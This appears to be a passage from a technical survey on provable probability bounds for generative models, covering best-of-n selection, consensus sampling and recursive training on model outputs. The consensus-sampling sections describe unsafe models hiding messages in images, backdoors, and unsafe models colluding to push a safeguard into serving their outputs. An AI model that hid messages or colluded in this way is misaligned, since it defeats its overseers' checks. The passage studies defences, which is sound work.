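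With selection, the count of tokens can start only at a block boundary, whereas a per-token ratio bound lets it start anywhere in a response. A 50-token passage can touch six ten-token blocks, so given the text up to the last boundary before the passage, its factor is at most n⁶. If the user supplies "Listen" in the prompt, the system makes fresh draws after it, and the factor for the first block is n again. The limit requires fresh draws at every block, so it fails if the system picks a long draft for its ending and then reuses that ending as a later block.

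### What selection cost in the copyright study

Vijayavallabh compared selection with anchored decoding, the per-token method that mixes a reference model with a stronger one. Both methods used the same small reference model, and selection used a separate chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to score the drafts. Another language model judged each method's responses to 500 ordinary prompts against the stronger model's responses, scoring a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

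Anchored decoding's guarantee limits the probability of a 50-token passage to below 1 at only one published setting, k = 0.5 nats per token. At that setting, it scored no better than a single draw from the reference. Selection with n = 64 scored 0.10 higher than a single draw, or about ten more wins per 100 comparisons. It also has a far stronger guarantee, limiting the probability of the median passage to about 10⁻⁶⁸, compared with 0.63 for anchored decoding.

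At high values of k, anchored decoding guarantees nothing and runs the stronger model almost unchanged. Which method then wins depends on how that model is run:

| Stronger model | Selection's lead at k = 0.5 | Selection's lead at k = 10 or 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, continuing plain text | +0.12 | +0.07 |
| Llama 70B base model | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| Llama 8B, temperature 0.7 and a repetition penalty | +0.03 | −0.07 |
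| Llama 8B, in its chat format | +0.12 | −0.14 |

The last row matters most for deployed systems, because developers normally run a chat model in its chat format. Selection also lost by 0.03 on AlpacaEval, a standard set of instructions, even when the 8B model continued plain text.

The judging was noisy. The main judge gave the same verdict in both presentation orders on only about a third of the items, so Vijayavallabh averaged the two orders. A more consistent judge also found that selection beat a single draw, but no humans rated the replies. Selection also returned 41 empty replies, which the judges often didn't penalise. If they are counted as losses, selection's lead over the 8B model at k = 10 is too small to distinguish from zero.

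On a server that runs only the reference model, the 64 draws took 21.8 times as much compute as one response from anchored decoding. The user may still wait less, because the server can make the draws in parallel and never runs the stronger model. In batched tests, selection took 0.22 to 0.51 times as long as anchored decoding. With only two draws, selection used about two thirds as much compute as anchored decoding but did worse by 0.03.

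Much of the gain also came from the scorer, Qwen, which is given the user's prompt and hasn't been shown to be free of the protected novels. When Vijayavallabh replaced Qwen with a model trained on openly licensed text and didn't give that model the prompt, the gain fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and it was no longer distinguishable from zero on the second judge's scores.

### Consensus sampling

Selection requires one reference that the developer trusts. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) covers the case where a developer has several models and believes that some of them are safe, but doesn't know which. It is mainly about harm that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. The hidden message does affect the probabilities, because the model that inserted it gives that image a much higher probability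 than the other models do.

The developer sets the number s of models to rely on and a maximum number of rounds R. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks one of the models at random and draws a response from it.
2. It computes the probability that every model gives to this response.
3. It accepts the response with probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities, divided by the average of all of them.

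If it rejects the response in all R rounds, it abstains and returns no answer.

Suppose there are three models and s = 2. If the models assign probabilities of 2, 3 and 4 in a billion to a response, the algorithm accepts it with probability 2.5/3, or 83%. If the third model assigns it 1,000 in a billion instead, the acceptance probability drops to 2.5/335, or 0.7%.

The chance of drawing a response in a given round is the average of all the models' probabilities for it. Multiplying by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s lowest, which can't exceed the average over any s models, including the s safest. Over R rounds, then,

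risk of the output ≤ R · average risk of the s safest models

This holds for every set of harmful responses, even one that nobody has described. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the algorithm behaves as if it made R draws from an even mixture of s safe models and then served one draw or none. It is therefore a form of selection with n = R, and the unsafe models can influence only which draw, if any, it serves.

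How often the algorithm abstains depends on the overlap between the safe models. The overlap is the sum, over all responses, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each response. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. Raising R from 20 to 50 lowers this bound from 12% to 0.5%, but it also raises the risk factor from 20 to 50.

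Two safe models can have almost no overlap on long text. If the safe models are the fair coin and the coin that lands heads 60% of the time from the earlier section, their overlap over 1,000 flips is below 0.002. If the third model gives no probability to anything they produce, the algorithm abstains more than 90% of the time at R = 64. Kalai and colleagues call low overlap a crucial limitation of the method. They expect more overlap in short, constrained answers such as chemical formulas, and they suggest training models to stay close to a shared small model. They also note that a good model tends to keep to the style it started in, so small differences between models needn't add up over a whole text.

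In a test on 30 image prompts, consensus sampling drew on one source that hid a 20-digit number in its images and two ordinary sources. It never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained 37% of the time for R = 1 and never for R = 4. But both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. Independently trained language models would be a much harder case.

The guarantee also fails if the models share a fault. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreak prompts, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in several models, while the same jailbreak prompt often works on many.

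### A version that always answers

In December 2025, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* criticised consensus sampling for abstaining too often. It also pointed out that unsafe models can collude by giving safe responses very low probabilities, which makes the algorithm reject them. The paper's alternative, reliable consensus sampling, stores the rejected responses. If all R rounds fail, it keeps at most s of them, choosing those with the highest acceptance probabilities. It then adds up the highest model probabilities for each one and returns the response with the largest sum.

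The risk bound then has an extra term equal to the chance that all R rounds fail times the chance that the fallback returns something harmful. The paper treats this term as negligible when R is large. But when overlap is low, nearly every run ends in the fallback, so the term can be close to 1.

In the image test, the fallback would have undone the protection at small R. With R = 2, both rounds fail a quarter of the time, and in eight ninths of those cases at least one rejected image comes from the source with the hidden number. That source gives its own image a probability of 1, so the fallback returns it. About 22% of prompts would therefore return an image with a hidden number, compared with almost none under the original algorithm.

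In the paper's simulations, the share of runs that returned a response from a safe model rose from 20% with the original algorithm to 83% with the new version, counting abstentions as failures. The original algorithm abstained in 72% of runs and returned a response from an unsafe model in about 8%. The new version never abstained, and it returned a response from an unsafe model in 17% of runs. When the unsafe models colluded, they supplied the response in about 16% of runs with the original algorithm and 32% with the new version. The new version therefore answers far more often but roughly doubles the frequency of responses from unsafe models, which makes it a poor choice when one such response could do serious damage.

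### Who supplies the draws

The biggest problem with using selection to stay close to human text is that nobody can collect 64 human replies to every prompt. The replies have to come from a base model instead, so the bound limits the output only relative to that model. If the base model writes a harmful reply 100,000 times as often as people do, selection with n = 64 may produce it 6.4 million times as often. Selection stops the effect of the developer's changes to the base model from growing with the length of the response, but it doesn't bring the base model closer to human text.

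A developer can reply that the distance from people doesn't matter if the base model rarely produces the harm, which the developer can check by sampling. If N draws for a prompt contain no harmful response, the base model's rate is at most 3/N by the earlier sampling formula, so selection's rate is at most 3n/N. Vijayavallabh calculates that for n = 64, limiting selection's rate to 1% this way takes 19,200 draws, or about seven minutes on one A100 graphics processor. A limit of one in a million would take 192 million draws, or about 1,200 hours.

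Testing the finished system directly would give the same limit for the same number of draws, since each served response uses 64 of them. The result from testing the reference, however, holds for every selection rule, so the developer can change the scorer without repeating the test.

The test covers only the prompts that the developer samples, and small changes to a prompt can affect the result. Vijayavallabh found that Llama-3.1-70B reproduced text from none of 50 protected passages when the prompt contained 14 tokens of the original, but from 31 when it contained 150. The test also requires reliably recognising harm in each draw, which is easier for copied text than for bad medical advice.

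When a reference model fails the test, selecting among drafts increases copying. Vijayavallabh trained several reference models on the protected passages and let a hostile scorer choose among 64 drafts, which increased copying by up to seven times. With references that had passed his tests, selection by a hostile scorer led to no copying from 100 passages. However, the largest openly licensed model to pass had only 7 billion parameters.

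### What selection can't produce

Like the event bound, the selection bound limits good responses. If the reference solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, selection with n = 64 solves it at most 0.64% of the time, even with a perfect scorer. On the factual questions in TriviaQA, selection answered 19% correctly, while anchored decoding reached 62%, but only at k = 20, where it runs the stronger model.

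A weak scorer can fail to pick the reference model's best drafts. In short biographies, the facts in the chosen drafts were no more accurate than the reference's usual 4%, although the best of the 64 drafts reached 51%. A good selection rule can help a lot. Taking the most common of 32 answers raised a 7-billion-parameter reference's accuracy on school maths problems from 32% to 55%, with a factor of only 32.

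Long tasks are harder because the reference's chance of completing one shrinks with every step. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the reference gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, so choosing among 64 complete attempts succeeds at most about 64 times in a million. Choosing among 64 versions of each step, with a checker that recognises a correct one, would almost always succeed, but this block-by-block selection can multiply the probability of a whole response by as much as 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶.

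## What happens to the bound when a model is trained on its own outputs?

Each limit so far has applied to a single model, but developers train new models partly on the output of older ones, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because web pages contain so much of it. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, cite an estimate that AI systems write up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. If a model overuses some kind of text, that text will be too common in its successor's training data, and training may increase the overuse further.

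### A limit for repeated training

Suppose a developer trains each new model on a mixture of responses. A fraction λ of them come from people and the rest from the previous model, whose largest sequence ratio to human text is r. The previous model gives a response y a probability of at most r · h(y), so the share of y in the mixture is at most

λ · h(y) + (1 − λ) · r · h(y)

Training doesn't reproduce its data exactly. Let κ be the largest factor by which the new model's probability for any response exceeds that response's share of the data. The new model's largest sequence ratio then satisfies

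r(next) ≤ κ · (λ + (1 − λ) · r)

This is an elementary calculation, not a published theorem, although a special case appears inside a published proof discussed below.

With no human text in the training data (λ = 0), the bound grows by a factor of κ each round, or κ^t after t rounds. With human text, the bound converges only if κ(1 − λ) is below 1, and it then approaches κλ / (1 − κ(1 − λ)).

κ applies to whole responses, so it grows with their length, like the factor in the event bound. If training raises each next-token probability by a factor of at most 1.01, κ can be as high as 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, for 500-token responses. The limit then converges only if less than 1/145 of the data is synthetic, so more than 99.3% must be human. For 1,000-token responses, the human share must exceed 99.995%.

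If a first model learns only from human text, its largest ratio is at most 145. The limits for its successors are:

| Human share of the data | Second model | Third model | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21,000 | 3.0 million | no limit |
| 50% | 10,600 | 764,000 | no limit |
| 90% | 2,230 | 32,400 | no limit |
| 99.5% | 249 | 324 | 522 |
| 99.9% | 166 | 169 | 169 |

If 40% of the data is synthetic, as estimated for Quora, κ must be below 2.5. Over 500 tokens, training can then raise each next-token probability by less than 0.2%.

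λ and κ alone can't give a better limit. Suppose people write a certain kind of response once in a million times, half of the data is human, and training multiplies the share of such responses by 145, up to 100%. These responses make up 0.0145% of the first model's output, 1.1% of the second's, 76% of the third's and all of the fourth's.

Tracking the per-token ratio instead would give a factor of only 1.01 for one round, but human text can't keep that ratio down in contexts that people rarely write. Suppose a model uses some opening 1,000 times as often as people do. If the next model's training data is half human text and half model output, only one in 1,001 of the responses with that opening is human, so the next model learns what comes after the opening almost entirely from its predecessor.

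When the synthetic text comes from several models, r in the formula becomes the average of their largest ratios, so one model with a very large ratio can raise the limit for all their successors. In experiments by Vu and colleagues, models trained on each other's outputs learned things missing from their own data but also became more alike on the tasks they shared.

### Keeping the best outputs

Developers often filter a model's outputs before training on them. Keeping the best of n can make a response up to n times as common, as the selection bound showed, so the recursion becomes

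r(next) ≤ κ · (λ + (1 − λ) · n · r)

The bound now converges only if κ · n · (1 − λ) is below 1, where λ is the fraction of training text written by humans. With κ = 145 and n = 4, that fraction must be above 99.8%.

The effect of filtering compounds even if training is perfect (κ = 1). Without human text in the training data, choosing the best of four outputs in each of ten rounds is equivalent to choosing the best of 4¹⁰, or about a million, outputs of the first model. If the filter ranks some kind of response above everything else and the first model produces it one time in a million, it will make up about 65% of the output after ten rounds.

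Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a softer filter. A user sees n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^reward, where the reward measures how much people like it. Let s be the number of synthetic examples per real example. If the first model matches the real data and

s < 1 / (n − 1)

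then in every later round the KL divergence from model to real data is at most −log(1 − s(n − 1)). In terms of the human share, the condition is λ > 1 − 1/n, or more than 75% for n = 4.

The theorem is about KL divergence, but its proof bounds the ratio for every output by 1 / (1 − s(n − 1)), which is the recursion above with κ = 1. With 80% real data and n = 4, no output becomes more than four times as probable as in the real data. The result depends on each new model reproducing its training mixture exactly, and even a 1% error per token would remove the guarantee for long text.

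Ferbach and colleagues prove that when a model is trained only on its own outputs, with no real data, the average of e^reward rises towards its maximum while its variance falls to zero. When n is very large, t rounds of this training have the same effect as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight 1/t, so each round weakens the penalty.

They illustrated this with CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. When the filter favoured aeroplanes and the data contained no real images, the model produced almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. In another test, the filter favoured images that a classifier labelled confidently, and the classes became increasingly unequal. When two thirds of the images were real, the classes stayed about equally common. At that mixture, the theorem guarantees stability only if the filter keeps one of every two generated images, but the experiment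 kept one of every 20, so the loop was stable well outside the guaranteed range.

### Model collapse and stability theorems

Models can degrade when they are trained repeatedly on generated data, which researchers call model collapse. A typical early sign is the loss of rare content. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves that collapse occurs in a simple case, where each model is a normal distribution fitted to samples from the previous one. With no real data, the expected spread shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round and approaches zero. Larger samples slow the collapse but don't prevent it.

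Losing rare content mainly violates the lower limit on the ratio, and keeping a little human text in the training data protects that limit. If a fraction λ of the data in each round is human text, a model that reproduces this mixture gives every human response at least λ times its human probability, however many rounds have passed. With 10% human text, for example, no response falls below a tenth of its human frequency. Human text does not protect the upper limit in the same way once training adds its own errors.

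The main theorem by Bertrand and colleagues gives a condition under which repeated training is stable:

s · (1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

As before, s is the number of synthetic examples per real one. The other terms describe the model and the data:

- ε is the Wasserstein distance between the real data and the best model that the chosen architecture allows. It measures how far, on average, one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
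- α measures how sharply the average log-probability of the real data falls as the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, move away from their best values.
- L limits how quickly this curvature can change from one example to another.

The first model's parameters must also start close enough to the best ones. If all these conditions hold, the parameters converge to the best values. Since Lε/α can't be negative, s must be below 1/2, so more than two thirds of the data must be real. With four real examples for each synthetic one and Lε/α = 1/3, the left side is 1/3, and the distance from the best parameters roughly halves each round.

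This theorem assumes unlimited samples. For finite samples, a second theorem keeps the models near the best one with high probability.

Ferbach and colleagues later relaxed the condition for unfiltered data. They require Lε < α and s < α/(2Lε), again with a first model close to the best one. Under this condition, each round needs less real data when the model can fit that data better. If Lε/α is 1/3, s can be almost 1.5, so about 40% real data is enough. If Lε/α is 0.01, about 2% is enough.

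Neither condition limits the ratio of the model's probabilities to those of human text. The models converge to the best one the architecture allows, but that model may still enormously overestimate the probability of some rare responses. This can happen even when the Wasserstein distance is small. In the first section's two-token counterexample, the ratio is a million, but only a thousandth of the probability would have to move to make the two distributions match.

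Bertrand and colleagues also retrained image generators. On CIFAR-10, a model called EDM stayed stable as long as the training data had no more synthetic images than real ones. On photographs of faces, it stayed stable only with fewer than half as many synthetic images as real ones. Every model they tested degraded when trained only on synthetic images.

### How quickly the share of real data may fall

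Those theorems assume that the share of real data stays constant. On the web, old human text remains available while generated text accumulates around it. Vu and colleagues examined what developers have disclosed about the training data for Llama, GPT and Phi. They conclude that the most realistic assumption is that developers keep some of the old data, add newly collected text, and train on a sample of both.

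In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) study a loop that starts with real data and adds an equally large batch of the latest model's output each round. By the thousandth model, only 0.1% of the data is real. They still prove that the models stay close to the true distribution with high probability, as long as the batches are large enough. The required batch size grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and the error bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

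An important step in their proof is that random errors from different rounds partly cancel. Adding up the largest possible change in every round, as the ratio recursion does, would give a much weaker result.

The theorem assumes that probabilities change smoothly with the parameters and that all the models allow the same set of outputs. Barzilai and Shamir also construct families of models that violate such assumptions. In one family, the first model is excellent, but the second already has a fixed chance of being badly wrong, even though all the original data is still in the training set.

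Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, add some new real data each round but assume that nobody can tell it from the generated data. For normal distributions, they find that the estimates converge to the truth if and only if a certain sum over all rounds is infinite. Each round's term in the sum is the real share of the new batch multiplied by that batch's share of all the data so far.

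If every batch is the same size, the batch in round t makes up about 1/t of the data. The estimates then converge if any constant, nonzero share of each batch is real text, because the sum of 1/t is infinite. The real share can even fall as 1/log t, which is about 14% in round 1,000, because the sum of 1/(t log t) is also infinite. If it falls as 1/√t, which is about 3% in round 1,000, the sum of 1/(t√t) is finite and the estimates don't converge.

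Convergence can be very slow, though. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the estimated mean converges at the best possible rate only if less than half of each batch is synthetic. With 10% real data, their set-up implies that the mean squared error falls as t^(−0.2), where t is the number of rounds, so halving the error takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many at the best rate.

In this setting, the ratio of the model's probability density to the true density can be unbounded even when the estimate is nearly perfect. If the model's variance is 1% too high, the ratio is about 236,000 at 50 standard deviations from the mean and keeps rising further out. The theorem is a good reason to expect the model's typical output to stay accurate, but it doesn't provide a value for c.

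Errors that recur in every round may not cancel. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, when each round of training includes a constant share of fresh real data. It finds that truncation error alone is enough to make the models drift progressively away from the real data.

### Do traits grow from round to round?

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a behavioural trait becomes stronger when models learn from their own outputs. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) The researchers first fine-tuned models on examples of one of seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity and superstitious optimism. In each later round, the latest model wrote new examples and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them.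 The loop contained no human text, so the recursion allows any overuse to grow by a factor of κ per round.

GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted the trait as growing if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait. When four base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters wrote free-form documents, the trait grew in 12 of 270 runs, or about 4%.

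Traits also rarely grew when chat models learned from their own answers, and the growth depended on the number of examples and the random seed. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, superstitious optimism grew when Roe and colleagues started with 24 examples and generated 30 or 40 new ones per round. With 26 starting examples, it almost disappeared by the sixth round. With larger datasets, traits stayed at about the same level, in one case for 20 rounds. When the researchers repeated the later rounds with new random seeds, optimism grew again in none of ten attempts and flattery in five of ten. Growth also tended to ruin the text, and one optimistic model eventually wrote little except lucky emojis.

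These results are reassuring about obvious traits but are weak evidence about the largest ratio. The score for each trait is an average over answers to 12 questions. If a dangerous reply became 100 times as common, from one in a million to one in 10,000, the average would hardly change.

Traits grew much more reliably under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. In each round, the researchers treated the latest model's outputs as preferred and the original model's as rejected, and continued training the latest model. Traits grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, while the text often stayed coherent. The branching factor initially rose along with the trait, so these models expressed it in more varied ways. The growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original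 model.

Roe and colleagues say the results differ because imitation copies the previous round's text imperfectly and loses some of the trait, whereas this form of DPO pushes the model further from the original each round. A company that repeatedly updates a model on feedback from users who like flattery could create the same pressure.

### Do stock phrases grow?

*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (Liu, 2026) measured common features of model-written prose. GPT-2 and four other small models each wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens per round, then trained on them with no human text added. After ten rounds, GPT-2 used connectives such as "however" and "moreover" 126% more often than at the start, hedges 44% more often and em dashes 29% more often. Exclamation marks fell by 99% and question marks by 92%. Constructions that need more nested grammar generally declined fastest. This pattern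 was absent when Liu trained the model on human text instead.

An increase of 126% over ten rounds averages about 8.5% per round, while the recursion with κ = 145 would allow a 145-fold increase per round. The comparison is rough because Liu's figures cover whole classes of words and compare GPT-2 with an earlier version of itself. A single phrase could have grown much faster.

*Break Step* (2026) tracks individual phrases, and its results depend strongly on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during sampling. When the researchers reused one seed in every round, a single phrase could appear in most samples within two or three rounds. "Car wash" appeared in 67% of the samples from Qwen3-1.7B in the second round and in 93% of those from Qwen2.5-1.5B in the third. With a new seed each round, the most common phrase from StableLM-2-1.6B kept changing and stayed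 below 8% of samples through eight rounds. The most common phrase from Minitron-4B changed until the fifth round and stayed between 2% and 10% of samples through the seventh.

The effect of the seed helps explain why a loop can be stable in practice even though the recursion gives no useful limit. The recursion has to cover the case where every round favours the same responses by the full factor κ. Errors accumulate when the seed is repeated, but with new seeds, different rounds favour different phrases and the errors partly cancel, as they do in Barzilai and Shamir's proof.

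Sampling settings and user preferences distort the text in the same direction every round. If a developer samples every round's text at a temperature of 0.7 and each new model reproduces that text's distribution exactly, ten rounds have the same effect as sampling once at 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, where a model almost always picks its most probable token. Adding human text to each round would counteract this.

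Milička and colleagues suggest that stock phrases spread among chat models because developers fine-tune new models on synthetic data from older ones. They offer this as a plausible but untested explanation. It fits the high frequency of the name "Elara" that Hamilton and Mimno found in OLMo's post-training data.
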